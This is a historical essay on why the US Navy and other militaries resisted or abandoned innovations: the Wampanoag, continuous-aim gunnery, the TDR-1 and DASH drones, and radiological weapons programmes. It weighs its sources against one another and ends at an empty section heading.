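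Another difficulty for the cultural reading is that three of the board's five members were engineers. They were not defending the deck officers' trade, though they may have had their own reasons to dislike Isherwood. John Ericsson, who designed the ironclad Monitor, could not stand Isherwood and had built the engines for one of the slower competing ships. The Naval Institute's article suggests that personal animosity influenced the report, which is a more plausible motive for this board than a general horror of steam.

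A shortage of coal still does not explain everything the board said. After a trial had shown what the original machinery could do, the board claimed that the superheating boilers were useless and that a smaller propeller would not reduce the ship's speed. It could have recommended laying the ship up intact in case of war. Instead, its proposals would have destroyed the ship's speed, the one quality the board admitted it had.

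Condemning the Wampanoag as a peacetime cruiser was probably sensible, and the case is weaker evidence for Morison's argument than its fame suggests. The Navy's record in the years that followed is better evidence. Other navies made great advances in hulls, armour, engines and guns between 1860 and 1880, and the Royal Navy built a fast cruiser, HMS Inconstant, partly in response to the Wampanoag. In 1877 the navy secretary, George Robeson, congratulated the country on not having built armoured fleets as other maritime nations had. A House committee found that by 1880 most of the Navy's warships could no longer fire a gun. Officers who preferred sail had some part in this, but so did Congress, which would not pay for anything else.

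Some writers credit the ship with a diplomatic success before the Navy gutted it. The Naval Institute's article quotes the merchant marine historian Marvin, who believed fear of the Wampanoag and its sisters persuaded Britain to submit the American claims over the Alabama to arbitration. Marvin called this one of the "great unwritten facts of history", but the article cites no British document to support it.

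### How to aim a gun from a rolling ship

The gunnery dispute is a clearer test because the new method used guns the Navy already had, with some changes to their gears and sights. It required neither a new fleet nor much coal.

Before 1898 a gun pointer, the sailor who aimed and fired, estimated the distance to the target. He turned a small wheel to raise the barrel to the right angle for that distance and left it there. He looked through open sights, much like those on a rifle, waited for the ship's roll to bring them onto the target, and pressed the firing button. The ship's roll therefore limited how fast he could shoot.

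The pointer also had to allow for his own reaction time by deciding to fire a little early, while the sights were still off the target. This delay varied from man to man, so each pointer had to learn his own through long practice. Some guns had telescopic sights, but these were fixed to the barrel, so the recoil drove them into the pointer's eye. Pointers used them only to estimate the range before firing.

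Captain Percy Scott of the Royal Navy found a better way to aim in 1898, while commanding HMS Scylla. During target practice in heavy weather, nearly all his gun crews shot badly, but one pointer did noticeably better. Scott saw that the man was unconsciously working his elevating wheel back and forth to cancel out part of the ship's roll.

Scott set out to make every pointer do this deliberately. He changed the gears so that a man could raise and lower the barrel quickly enough to follow the target through the whole roll. He put the telescope on a sleeve so that the barrel could recoil without moving the sight. For training, he rigged a small target that moved up and down at the muzzle. The pointer followed it and shot at it with a small-calibre rifle fitted inside the gun, so a crew could practise every day. In action, a pointer could keep his sights on the enemy and fire as soon as the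 gun was loaded, instead of waiting for the next roll. Within a year the Scylla was setting records.

Morison reports that in 1899 five American ships fired for five minutes each at an old lightship 1,600 yards away and hit it twice, both times in the sails. Six years later a single naval gunner made 15 hits in one minute at the same range, on a target 75 feet by 25 feet, and half of them landed in a bull's-eye 50 inches square. The comparison somewhat overstates the new method's advantage, since it sets five ships against one man, probably an exceptional shot, and the targets differed. Morison also says that accuracy in the two navies rose by about 3,000 percent in six years, but he asks his readers to take his word for it.

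The old method of gunnery was inaccurate. In the Spanish-American War of 1898, American ships fired 9,500 shots at close and varying ranges, and 121 hit, or about one in eighty.

### Sims and the Bureau of Ordnance

William Sims, an American junior officer, met Scott in 1900 when both were serving off China. Scott taught him the method and helped him alter the gear on Sims's ship, and after a few months Sims's gun crews were also making remarkable scores. Over two years Sims sent 13 official reports to Washington. The reports gave the records of Scott's ships and his own, described the equipment and training, and explained why most American guns could not use the method without changes. The guns' elevating gear was often too slow and stiff, and the cross wires in their telescopes were so thick that they hid the target.

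The Bureau of Ordnance, which was responsible for guns, and the Bureau of Navigation filed Sims's reports without replying, and cockroaches ate parts of some of them. Sims then used deliberately offensive language and sent copies to other officers in the fleet, which made the reports harder to ignore.

The chief of the Bureau of Ordnance finally answered that American equipment was as good as British equipment, so any fault must lie with the men, and training them was the job of the ships' officers. He also said continuous-aim firing was impossible. The bureau had tested it at the Washington Navy Yard, where five men working the elevating gear of a six-inch gun could not move the barrel fast enough to make up for a roll of five degrees in ten seconds.

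The bureau had run this test on solid ground. A heavy barrel resists changes in its motion. At sea this helps the pointer, because the barrel tends to keep its direction while the ship rolls underneath it. He turns the wheel mainly to stop the gears from dragging the barrel along with the ship. On land the barrel starts at rest, and the men have to swing its whole weight up and down to imitate the roll. The bureau had therefore tested a much harder task than the one at sea. It was also wrong about equipment, because it compared American guns with standard British ones rather than those Scott had modified.

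The bureau's officers may have believed their result, and a failed test is a good reason to doubt a weapon. Morison lists honest disbelief among their motives. But Scott's ships and some American ones were already using the method when the bureau's chief declared it impossible, and Sims had sent the chief the scores. The bureau could have repeated the test on a ship.

Officials commenting on Sims's later reports called him a crack-brained egotist and accused him of falsifying evidence. Sims, still a lieutenant, wrote directly to President Theodore Roosevelt. Late in 1902 Roosevelt brought him home and made him Inspector of Target Practice, a post he held for the remaining six years of the administration. By 1905 continuous-aim firing was standard in the US Navy, according to The Engines of Our Ingenuity, a radio series from the University of Houston.

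### What the bureau was defending

Morison begins with the ordinary explanations for the Navy's resistance. Sims was an obscure junior officer 8,000 miles away, criticising equipment that the readers of his reports had designed. The Navy had also just won a war using its old gunnery methods, so few people saw a need to improve them.

Morison thinks the most important reason, though a less obvious one, was that the men in Washington were protecting their society, even if they did not know it. Better gunnery led to changes in shipboard routine, ship design and fleet tactics. Gunnery officers, whom nobody had taken very seriously, became some of the most powerful men on board after 1903 and rose on the promotion lists.

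This is hard to test because Morison infers the motive from later changes and allows that the officers were not conscious of it, so nothing they wrote could count against him. New gears and telescopes also threatened a naval career much less than the replacement of sails by engines did. The ordinary explanations seem sufficient here, particularly the embarrassment of the men who had designed the equipment. Sims's written attacks made that embarrassment worse. Morison admired him but thought the attacks left self-respecting opponents unable to give way without looking weak or wrong.

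Morison also used the episode to support the naval strategist Alfred Thayer Mahan's view that no military service can reform itself. The refusal did end much as Posen's theory predicts, with a civilian leader backing a maverick officer. But serving officers had discovered the method, proved it and begun using it before President Roosevelt intervened, so he only had to overrule two offices in Washington rather than reform the whole navy.

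### Fourteen years and two years

Outsiders also had authority over the navy in 1869, but they sided against the fast steamship. The navy secretary followed the board's advice, Congress wanted to save money, and no politician had much reason to rescue an expensive ship built for a war that had not happened. Sims had an easier case to make to outsiders because anyone could count the holes in a target, while the value of a fast commerce raider depended on what war the country expected to fight. His reform was also far cheaper than the engines, coal and overseas bases that a steam fleet required.

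Rivalry had a less direct effect. The United States did not face an imminent naval war in either 1869 or 1902, though by 1902 it had recently fought Spain and was building a large modern fleet. Even so, British scores gave Sims his best proof that American gunnery was poor. Foreign progress also helped to end the long preference for sail, but Congress did not authorise the first steel ships of a new fleet until 1883, and even these carried sails.

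No enemy took advantage of the delay, but the Navy's designers had fallen behind. When Congress authorised the cruiser Charleston in 1885, the Navy bought the plans from the British shipbuilder Armstrong, then discovered that the engine parts in the drawings came from the ships of three countries and did not fit together. The Charleston finally equalled the Wampanoag's speed.

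## Two attack drones the US Navy gave up, 1942 to 1970

During the Second World War, carrier aircraft replaced the battleship's guns as the US Navy's main weapon. *The Beginning of the End* (Pretzinger, 2021) traces the change to the attack on Pearl Harbor, which destroyed American battleships but happened to miss the carriers. Aviation has been the Navy's leading branch ever since. Yet between 1942 and 1970 the Navy bought two types of unmanned attack aircraft, put each into service and then gave it up.

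The TDR-1 was a small plane with a television camera in its nose, and Navy crews flew it into Japanese positions in 1944. DASH, the Drone Anti-Submarine Helicopter, carried torpedoes from destroyers in the 1960s. Operators steered both by remote control and chose the targets.

The TDR-1 was ready too late for the job the Navy had ordered it for, and DASH kept crashing into the sea. Pilots also played a part in each case, but a smaller one than enthusiasts tend to suggest when they describe both drones as machines ahead of their time that pilots killed off.

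### Television and the flying torpedo

The main source for the early history is *Radio Controlled Aircraft*, a chapter of the Navy's official history of its electronics (Howeth, 1963). In 1934 Vladimir Zworykin, a television pioneer at the Radio Corporation of America (RCA), proposed a flying missile to Navy officials. They thought it too heavy and complicated, and doubted that it would penetrate its target. He tried again in 1937, and on 27 February a board of officers reported against the proposal. The chief of naval operations, the Navy's senior officer, agreed that the situation did not justify spending money on experiments.

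That decision stood until March 1940, when war looked more likely and the Bureau of Aeronautics, which bought the Navy's aircraft, began converting a torpedo plane to radio control. Howeth admits that the Navy was slow to see what guided missiles could do. In the board's defence, the Navy had no television set to test in an aircraft until February 1940, so in 1937 the officers had only an idea to judge.

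The Navy was already using radio-controlled planes as targets. Lieutenant Commander Delmar Fahrney, who took charge of the work in July 1936, named these planes "drones". In August 1938 the carrier Ranger's exceptionally well-trained gunners fired at a drone during two passes over the ship and missed it both times. The exercise alarmed the Navy about its own defences. It also suggested that a drone carrying explosives might reach an enemy ship, a weapon Fahrney had been requesting almost since he started.

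Tests in 1940 showed that an operator flying a mile and a half behind a drone could steer it into a target consistently. In August 1941 the Naval Aircraft Factory reported that all but three of about fifty simulated torpedo attacks using television were satisfactory. For 40 minutes the control pilot could not see the drone and flew it by the picture alone, which stayed clear up to six miles away. *A Brief History of Early Unmanned Aircraft* (Keane and Carr, 2013) dates these runs to the summer of 1942, but Howeth cites a factory letter dated 22 August 1941.

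A week after Pearl Harbor, Captain Oscar Smith wrote to the chief of naval operations to propose a radio-controlled attack plane, which he argued would be "a suicide pilot who will not falter". He had not heard of Fahrney's project, which had the same aim. Smith asked to run the programme even though he was not an aviator, and he was running it within months.

Smith arranged trials against moving targets in the spring of 1942. In Narragansett Bay, a drone dropped a dummy torpedo 300 feet from the destroyer Aaron Ward, and the torpedo passed under the full length of the ship. In Chesapeake Bay, a drone controlled from a plane 11 miles behind it crashed into a raft under tow at eight knots. The officers who observed the trials praised the drone's accuracy, though nobody had been shooting at it. They also listed what it still lacked, including a way for the control plane's crew to locate the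 drone in poor visibility.

### How a crew flew the TDR-1

In combat, the TDR-1 dropped its wheels after take-off, since it would not be landing. The crew of a TBM Avenger torpedo bomber followed the drone and guided it by radio towards the target area. A radio altimeter helped keep it from flying into the ground or the sea. A camera in its nose sent a picture to a five-inch screen in the Avenger's rear cockpit. According to Air & Space magazine's *The First Drone Strike—in 1944*, the green, high-contrast image was too crude for watching a baseball game but good enough for spotting a ship on the horizon.

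Once the controller could make out the target on the screen, he usually steered the drone and its 2,000-pound bomb straight into it, but he could also release the bomb by radio. The Avenger's crew could stay miles from the enemy's guns. The drone had a removable cockpit so that a pilot could fly it between bases or take over during tests.

RCA was also developing a radar device, the "supersniffer", that would search an area and lock onto whatever ship it found. By mid-1943 the device had guided a drone towards a moving tanker from two miles away, which Howeth calls the first successful radar homing test on a moving target. With this equipment the TDR-1 would have come close to being an autonomous weapon, but the crews who took it into combat relied on television instead.

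### Orders for 200, 3,000 and 388

In March 1942 the Navy ordered 100 TDR-1 assault drones from the Interstate company and 100 of a similar model from its own factory. Admiral Ernest King, who headed the Navy, saw films of the trials in early May and wanted the weapon in combat as soon as possible. On 22 May his deputy raised the total order from 200 to 1,000.

The Bureau of Aeronautics then calculated that to reach the delivery rate King's staff wanted, it would have to begin with contracts for 5,000 drones, at a cost of about $235 million. The programme would also need 10,000 people, including 1,300 aviators. On 29 June the bureau's chief, Rear Admiral John Towers, asked to reduce the number of drones to 500, and King's office agreed. In March 1943 King's deputy raised it to 3,000. The bureau objected again, and they settled on 2,000. A year later the Navy cut the total to 388. Parsch (2003),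 in *Interstate BQ-4/TDR*, counts 189 TDR-1s built.

In late 1941 Towers's bureau suggested giving the project 100 obsolete torpedo planes, and in January 1942 he pressed for a radio-controlled attack aircraft. But after Pearl Harbor the Navy needed even its obsolete planes, so the drone had to be a new design. Towers insisted that firms outside the aircraft industry build it, because he did not want to burden overworked aircraft factories with a weapon that had never seen combat. The bicycle maker Schwinn assembled the metal frames, and the piano maker Wurlitzer supplied the pressed wood.

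This kept the drone from competing with other production but made it slow. The TDR-1 had two 220-horsepower engines and flew at about 140 miles an hour. After inspecting the first 12 assault drones, a Navy board recommended in January 1943 that the service develop the controls for the most advanced bomber it could get.

In the autumn of 1943 Smith went to the Pacific Fleet's headquarters to discuss using the drones. Admiral Chester Nimitz, the fleet's commander, refused to spare carriers or airfields for an experiment. He needed every carrier to support landings or contain the Japanese fleet, and he thought the drones too slow and clumsy. He suggested converting dive bombers instead. Marzluff (2016), in *Innovation From the Sea*, adds that Nimitz was reluctant to accept an untried weapon while his existing forces were doing so well.

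Towers's condition was reasonable in 1942, but it helped produce an aircraft that Nimitz had good reason to turn down in 1943. The drone was kept out of combat partly because of its inadequate engines, and it could not get proper ones until it had proved itself there.

The drone's supporters added to the delay. King and his deputy wanted its first use to be large and sustained, so that the Japanese would have no time to find a countermeasure. An early plan called for 18 squadrons and 162 control planes. Starting on a large scale made tactical sense, but it ruled out the small combat trial that might have persuaded Nimitz.

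Captain H. B. Temple took over the guided-missile programme in February 1944. He advised King that American forces were advancing too quickly to have much use for the drone and recommended reducing the project to a combat test. King approved, and the cut to 388 followed in March. Temple also objected that carrier planes could not control the drones as then equipped. Howeth does not explain this problem, which is puzzling because the Avenger was a carrier plane. Keane and Carr also report that experiments aboard two ships had found it feasible to operate the TDR-1 from fleet carriers.

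### Forty-six drones in the Solomon Islands

Special Task Air Group One (STAG-1) was responsible for the combat test. It had prepared to join an attack on Eniwetok planned for May 1944, but American forces took the island in February. STAG-1 went to the Solomon Islands in June instead, but by then the main fighting had moved far to the north.

On 30 July its crews sent four drones against a derelict Japanese freighter beached near Guadalcanal. Three hit the ship, and two of those exploded. After seeing film of the attack, senior officers at Pearl Harbor allowed the unit to begin combat operations.

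The first mission, on 27 September, shows how hard it is to count hits. Four drones flew 55 miles to attack Japanese anti-aircraft guns mounted on a beached merchant ship at Bougainville. One went down at sea. Another crashed 30 yards behind the guns, and its bomb failed to explode. A third probably hit the side of the ship, and the fourth flew through anti-aircraft fire and exploded in the middle of the ship. Three of the four drones therefore reached the target area, scoring one certain hit and one probable hit.

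Over the next month STAG-1 attacked gun positions, bridges, caves and a lighthouse, some of them 160 miles away. It flew its last mission on 26 October, and the Navy disbanded it the next day.

Most sources agree that the unit used 46 drones in combat. Keane and Carr report that 29 reached the target area and 18 succeeded. Other accounts count all 29 as hits. According to Air & Space magazine, 15 drones were lost on the way, and perhaps half of the remaining 31 hit the target or came close enough to damage it. A museum page lists 31 hits from 50 drones.

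| Count | Launched | Reached the target area | Hits | Hits per drone launched | Hits per drone that arrived |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keane and Carr | 46 | 29 | 18 | 39% | 62% |
| Air & Space magazine | 46 | 31 | about 15, including damaging near misses | about 33% | about 50% |
| Every arrival counted as a hit | 46 | 29 | 29 | 63% | 100% |
| Museum page | 50 | not stated | 31 | 62% | not known |

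Keane and Carr's version is the most convincing, because it explains where both 18 and 29 come from. The museum's figure may include the July demonstration, since adding the demonstration's four drones to the 46 makes 50, and adding its two explosions to the 29 arrivals makes 31. This is only a guess, but if it is right, most of the museum's 31 "hits" are arrivals.

The 62 percent in Keane and Carr's row mainly measures how well a controller could aim by television. An admiral deciding whether to buy the weapon would care more about the 39 percent, which counts the drones that never arrived, since a drone that crashes on the way costs as much as one that hits. If each drone had a 39 percent chance of hitting, independently of the others, a commander would have to launch five to have a 90 percent chance of at least one hit. At 62 percent, he would need three.

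It would also help to know why 17 of the 46 drones failed to arrive, but neither Keane and Carr nor Air & Space magazine divides the losses by cause. James Hall, one of the drone pilots, recalled that the tropical climate wrecked electronic equipment, a problem that better sealing and maintenance might have fixed. If Japanese gunners shot down many of the drones, the Navy would have needed a faster aircraft.

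A third of the drones hit their targets, which was still a respectable result for 1944. In Europe that year, the Army Air Forces loaded worn-out B-17 bombers with explosives and tried to fly them by radio into German fortifications. Two men had to get each bomber into the air and then parachute out. According to Keane and Carr, none of the bombers hit its assigned target. Joseph Kennedy Jr., the future president's brother, died in a similar Navy project when his plane exploded in the air. No Americans were killed in the TDR-1's combat operations. But the Navy had designed it to attack ships, and its targets were mostly stationary and belonged to Japanese units that the Allied advance had already bypassed.

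### Politics or bad timing

Air & Space magazine blames the drone's end on military politics, general scepticism and a habit of dismissing other people's inventions. The Navy's haste in disbanding STAG-1 gives this some support, since a day was too short to study the results carefully. Temple and Nimitz both put carrier aircraft first. Marzluff, a naval aviator, concludes from a century of Navy drones that the Navy itself has been the greatest obstacle to them, especially through weak advocacy and discord among its communities.

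King and his deputy supported the TDR-1 for two years, and few weapons have had such senior backing, so weak advocacy does not describe its case very well. It did lack support lower down, among operational officers, because STAG-1 was small and new and no established group of officers in the Pacific depended on the drone for their careers.

The dates fit a more ordinary explanation better. King approved the programme in May 1942, when the United States was losing the Battle of the Atlantic, had not yet won at Midway and was short of carriers. By 1944 the Navy had enough carriers, and their crewed aircraft were winning the war. Keane and Carr report that by then its leaders saw little value in a one-way weapon for a carrier group. Parsch says the Navy had in effect ended the programme before the combat missions began, because of delays, mediocre test results and the success of conventional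 weapons.

So the Navy did not give up the drone because of its hit rate. Nimitz's objection was about what else his carriers and airfields could be doing, and even a much better score against bypassed gun positions would not have answered it. Someone who suspects politics can still fairly complain that the Navy made up its mind before it had the evidence.

Politics mattered more earlier, when the Navy was deciding who should pay for an unproven weapon. If it had backed Zworykin in 1937, it might have had a better drone by 1942, when it badly wanted one. The delay would then be the more damaging refusal, although RCA might not have been able to make the television equipment light enough much sooner.

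The Navy tried again in August and September 1952, during the Korean War, when crews on the carrier Boxer launched six radio-controlled Hellcat fighters against bridges, tunnels and power plants in North Korea. Each carried a 1,000-pound bomb and a television camera. Fewer than half succeeded, and the Navy dropped the idea. It seems to have kept finding drones not quite good enough, rather than holding a settled prejudice against them.

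### A torpedo carrier for old destroyers

DASH began with the officers who ran destroyers. By the mid-1950s their sonar could detect a submarine nearly 10,000 yards away, much farther than they could throw a depth charge. Firing a torpedo through the water wouldn't solve the problem, according to Naval Gazing's *DASH* (2026), because even at 40 knots it would take seven and a half minutes to travel that far. By then, a submarine moving at 20 knots could be some 5,000 yards from where it started.

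Carrying the torpedo through the air and dropping it near the submarine, where it could home in on the target by sound, was much quicker. The Navy was developing a rocket called ASROC to do this. But the rocket was unguided, and its launcher was bulky and expensive for the Second World War destroyers that the Navy was modernising to avoid the cost of replacing them. A new sonar, the SQS-26, was also supposed to detect submarines well beyond ASROC's range. A full-size helicopter would not fit on the destroyers.

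In April 1958 the Navy hired Gyrodyne, a small company on Long Island, to turn its one-man Rotorcycle helicopter into a drone. The Rotorcycle had two sets of blades, one above the other, and took up very little deck space. Without a pilot it could lift a torpedo. According to TIME's *Dash It All*, the Navy planned to give two drones to each of its 250-odd destroyers so the ships could strike submarines up to 15 miles away.

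A controller on deck started the flight, using two knobs for heading and altitude and a stick for direction. He then handed over to a second controller inside the ship, whose screen showed the submarine's position from sonar and the drone's from radar. This controller flew the drone over the submarine to release either one or two homing torpedoes or a nuclear depth bomb. The drone then flew back, and the deck controller landed it. In rough seas, the drone could lower a line for the crew to guide it in.

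DASH first flew without a pilot in August 1960, and the main version reached the fleet by 1963. The destroyer refits were running ahead of schedule, so Gyrodyne and the Navy rushed the testing. According to *Gyrodyne DSN/QH-50 DASH*, a technical history of the aircraft, 27 drones crashed in the first two months of operations. Naval Gazing repeats a later criticism that the Navy accepted DASH mainly because it had already put landing decks on the destroyers and would have looked foolish with nothing to land on them. If so, bureaucratic politics first led the Navy to adopt DASH before it was ready.

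### How the Navy lost 411 drones

By June 1970 the Navy had lost 411 of the 746 drones built, or 55 percent. Naval Gazing attributes about 80 percent of the losses to electronic failures, about 10 percent to pilot error, and the rest to other problems. To save money, the designers had put in almost no backup systems, so if one electronic part failed on the drone or the ship, the drone usually crashed into the water.

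Defense Media Network also gives the figure of 80 percent but describes the cause differently. In its account, the drone sent back no signal to show whether it had carried out a command. It was also hard to see on radar and had no transponder, a device that answers a radar signal and makes an aircraft easier to track. A controller could therefore lose a drone even when no part had broken. The two explanations are compatible, since a controller with so little information would also have been slow to notice a fault. Sailors joked that the most common announcement on a destroyer was "DASH officer, bridge", which summoned the officer after he had lost a drone.

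The designers had expected some losses. A drone cost about $100,000 and an ASROC booster about $5,000, so a drone that survived 20 attacks would pay for itself. In 1968 the Navy lost one drone for every 80 hours of flying, or about $1,250 an hour. If an attack took an hour, DASH was still much cheaper per attack than ASROC. This comparison leaves out the torpedoes, which both weapons needed, and any drones the enemy shot down.

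But there was no war against Soviet submarines, and DASH crews needed far more practice than ASROC crews. The Navy was losing drones in training without sinking anything. Its calculations were wrong for peacetime, though they might have been right for the war it had planned for.

*Gyrodyne DSN/QH-50 DASH* dates the end of production to 1969 and attributes it to hurried development, poor training and the late sonar, while Naval Gazing dates it to 1968 and emphasizes the loss rate. Boeing also stopped making the drone's engine in April 1968. Gyrodyne flew a version with a different engine in September 1969, but the Navy did not buy it.

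The SQS-26 sonar took much longer to develop than expected, and many of the DASH destroyers never received it. Those ships were left with drones that could fly farther than the ships could detect a submarine. In 1970 Congress's auditors, the General Accounting Office (GAO), reviewed both programmes in *Adverse Effects Of Producing Drone Anti-Submarine Helicopters Before Completion Of Development* and *Adverse Effects of Producing the AN/SQS-26 Surface Ship Sonar System*. The titles suggest that the two reviews reached similar conclusions. The Navy cancelled DASH around the end of 1970.

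### Who was responsible for DASH

The best-known defence of the drone is *How The Navy Failed DASH*, published by the Gyrodyne Helicopter Historical Foundation. *How The Navy Failed DASH* argues that naval aviators feared drones would replace them and withheld support from the programme. The foundation is a party to the dispute, because it exists to honour the manufacturer and its aircraft and owns the company's trademark.

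The foundation relies mainly on a letter that Lieutenant Commander Ira Anderson sent to the chief of naval operations in September 1970. Anderson also believed in DASH, but his letter is more useful than the argument the foundation builds on it. He wrote that officers learned quickly to control the drone, did the job for about two years and were then "lost forever to the system". Nobody had built a simulator to teach them how to handle an emergency in flight. Surface officers in the destroyer commands operated DASH, but aviators administered it. The aviation command had to pay for a weapon it did not control, and it ranked DASH last for funding. Anderson had also heard arguments about whether the drone was an aircraft.

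This is close to what Rosen's theory predicts for a weapon without a promotion path. Anderson did not accuse the aviators of sabotage, and wrote that no single person or command was responsible. The Navy still has this kind of trouble. More than fifty years later, GAO advised it to set up an organisation for its robotic systems and define who was responsible for what.

Aviators did resent the drone. Roger Connor, a curator at the National Air and Space Museum, told Smithsonian magazine for *D.A.S.H. Goes to War* that they saw it as "a reckless intrusion onto their turf". These drones crashed often, so "reckless" may have been a fair description, even if the aviators were also protecting their territory.

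Japan's experience suggests that better upkeep might have saved many of the American drones. Japan's navy bought 17 and flew them until 1977, reportedly losing only three, or 18 percent, against 55 percent for the Americans. Figures for flying hours would make the comparison much stronger, since drones that seldom fly are less likely to be lost. Naval Gazing also doubts reports of a perfect Japanese record and says the Japanese may have replaced the electronics.

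Better maintenance could not have made up for the missing backup systems or let a controller know what his drone was doing. Most of the blame therefore belongs to the design and the rush to produce it, though neglect made the effects of both worse. The Navy had the money and time to fix some of these faults, and the second main version, delivered from 1966, was more reliable. But Anderson complained that nobody had significantly updated the system since its introduction.

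### The crewed helicopter and the drone's other jobs

Even a reliable DASH would have had a serious competitor by 1970. As sonar ranges grew, ships could detect submarines at distances where sonar gave only a rough position. An aircraft then had to search the area before dropping a torpedo, and DASH could not search. The Navy looked into a version that would drop sonobuoys, floating devices that pick up underwater sound and radio it back to the ship. It instead chose the SH-2 Seasprite, a small crewed helicopter whose radar could also detect enemy ships.

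This choice put aviators back on destroyers, and the foundation treats it as their victory. But helicopter pilots did not dominate the Navy. Pretzinger, who flew Navy helicopters, describes a community that struggled for influence within naval aviation for decades. The Seasprite also did the job better. Connor agrees that crewed helicopters became the preferred weapon once ships could carry them, although the smallest of the old destroyers could not.

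The aviators' resentment probably made it easier to cancel DASH, but the losses and the Seasprite are enough to explain why the Navy stopped using it against submarines. They explain less well why the Navy gave up the drone's other uses. Off Vietnam, crews had fitted some DASH drones with television cameras and used them to spot where a ship's shells landed. Naval Gazing calls this reasonably successful, probably because the electronics had improved. Ships sent the drones on flights that would have been dangerous for an aircrew.

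Anderson suggested 17 further jobs for the drone, from laying mines to relaying radio messages, and pointed out that the United States had lost 4,060 crewed helicopters in Vietnam. He made the modest recommendation that one captain take charge of the remaining drones. The Navy put them in storage and later used many as targets.

Budgets were falling after Vietnam, and Keane and Carr describe a loss of interest in drones across the American services that lasted about a decade, so the Navy did not single out DASH. Still, in 1970 it had a working spotter drone and ships equipped to fly it, and it did not bring drones back to the fleet until the late 1980s, when it introduced the Pioneer, a surveillance aircraft.

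## Radiological weapons in five countries

Radiological weapons spread radioactive material without a nuclear explosion. No country put them into service, whereas the Navy used the TDR-1 and DASH before giving them up. The United States, the Soviet Union and Iraq built and tested prototypes. Britain studied the idea for about fifteen years but built nothing. Egypt may have tried to buy what it needed abroad.

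Samuel Meyer, Sarah Bidgood and William Potter described the American and Soviet programmes in a 2020 article. Three years later, Potter, Bidgood and colleagues compared all five programmes in *Death Dust* and found no evidence that any state had ever deployed a radiological weapon. Some of the defence officials who first considered such weapons thought their development was horrific but inevitable.

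No treaty led these countries to give up radiological weapons. In 1948 the United Nations listed "radioactive material weapons" among the weapons of mass destruction but did not ban them. The United States and the Soviet Union negotiated a draft convention in the 1970s, long after both had stopped work, but could not get it adopted. In International Security's 2021 podcast *The Little-Known History of Radiological Weapons*, Bidgood said there was still no international mechanism against developing or using them.

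### The American programme, 1941 to 1953

In May 1941 a report by the National Academy of Sciences listed radiological weapons first among three military uses of atomic energy, ahead of the atomic bomb. Later that year British physicists calculated that a bomb was feasible, and attention turned to the bomb. This history comes mainly from the 1995 report of an official inquiry, the Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments (ACHRE).

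The idea returned in the spring of 1943 as a fallback, because nobody knew whether the bomb would be ready in time. Robert Oppenheimer, the bomb project's scientific director, discussed an offensive use with the physicist Enrico Fermi but thought it impractical unless it could kill half a million people. The proposal seems to have gone no further.

American officials also feared that Germany would use such a weapon first. General Leslie Groves, who ran the bomb project, worried that the Germans might contaminate the invasion routes on D-Day. He had General Eisenhower warned, and the Allies drew up a plan, Operation Peppermint, to detect an attack and treat the soldiers, but never needed it. The British had taken the threat less seriously. King (2022), in *A weapon too far*, quotes an official who said the Americans were anxious because they "have never experienced a raid on a town". After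 the war, Allied investigators found little German interest in the weapon.

Interest in radiological weapons revived in 1946, when an underwater nuclear test in the Pacific contaminated a fleet of target ships. The new supporters disagreed about the weapon's purpose. Joseph Hamilton, a scientist at Berkeley, thought it could be a strategic weapon against cities. Others thought it could be more humane than ordinary weapons, because an army could make an area temporarily uninhabitable without having to kill the people in it.

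The Atomic Energy Commission and several parts of the Defense Department started competing programmes. In May 1948 they set up a joint panel under the chemist W. A. Noyes to combine the programmes. The panel assigned the study of production to the Commission and most of the rest, including the weapons themselves, to the Army Chemical Corps.

The Chemical Corps was responsible for poison gas, which the United States had not used in the war. Bidgood says that some bureaucracies saw radiological weapons as a new reason to exist, and the Corps fits that description well. ACHRE counted 65 field tests that the Corps ran at Dugway Proving Ground in Utah from 1949 to 1952, though the inquiry's charter, reproduced in DOE's *Human Radiation Experiments*, had mentioned only six. The tests used prototypes on a much smaller scale than a war would have required, so they showed that the Corps could build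 a device but not that it had a usable weapon.

In 1952 the Corps proposed a large expansion, with a much bigger test the following year. Hamilton, who promoted the weapon and also chaired the panel that reviewed the tests' safety, wanted to go ahead. The 1953 tests never took place, and the test programme ended, leaving only research on defence.

ACHRE could not fully establish why the program ended, but it identified two causes. The next stage required expensive new production plants just as the military budget was shrinking at the end of the Korean War. By 1953 only the Chemical Corps was still strongly interested in the weapon, so nobody else vouched for it when people asked what it could do that other weapons could not.

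Potter and colleagues add that supporters of the American program never won over the other services, Congress or the executive branch, or found a high-level patron. They also didn't use the most obvious argument for a new weapon, that the enemy was building one. The Soviet Union was developing radiological weapons, but American intelligence didn't know.

### The Soviet Union and Iraq

Potter and colleagues borrow a contrast from the political scientist Matthew Evangelista, who compared how the two superpowers developed weapons. In the United States, scientists and the officers they worked with came up with ideas and then had to build support for them. In the Soviet Union, senior leaders gave the orders, usually in response to something the Americans were doing.

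The Soviet radiological programme followed this pattern closely. In 1941 Soviet scientists suggested that the poisonous effects of fission might have a military use, but officials turned them down. The following year Alan Nunn May, a British physicist spying for Moscow, warned his handlers about a possible German weapon, but according to King they were not much impressed. Work began in about 1947, once Soviet intelligence learned of the American interest, which it probably overestimated.

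The Soviet Union worked on radiological weapons for about ten years and tested prototypes, some of which harmed the testers. The programme had more senior supporters than the American one, but by 1958 they had died, retired or moved on, and the programme faded. Potter and colleagues also attribute this to the end of the American programme, competition from chemical and nuclear weapons, and obstacles within the Soviet arms industry. They consider health and safety a smaller factor.

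Iraq tried to develop a radiological weapon in 1987, late in its war with Iran. The Military Industrialization Corporation, run by Saddam Hussein's son-in-law Hussein Kamel, was unusually open to scientists' ideas for new weapons. It worked with the country's atomic energy commission, and Iraq tested three prototypes.

After the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq gave United Nations inspectors a 1987 report on its radiological bomb project. The Wisconsin Project, a private American group, later published it, according to the Arms Control Association's *Iraqi Radiological Weapons Program Detailed*. The report concluded that Iraq could make such a bomb, but the Iraqi air force wanted a study of whether it could be made lighter.

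In a United Nations document excerpted by the Federation of American Scientists, Iraq said it had shelved its radiological weapons project at the end of 1987 after poor test results and problems with handling the material safely. In mid-1988 the Corporation gave the leadership a summary of the arguments for and against the project, but the leadership did not take it up. This is Iraq's own account, written for inspectors it had strong reason to mislead. There is little to check it against, since Potter and colleagues found that even senior inspectors remembered little about the programme.

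### Britain and Egypt

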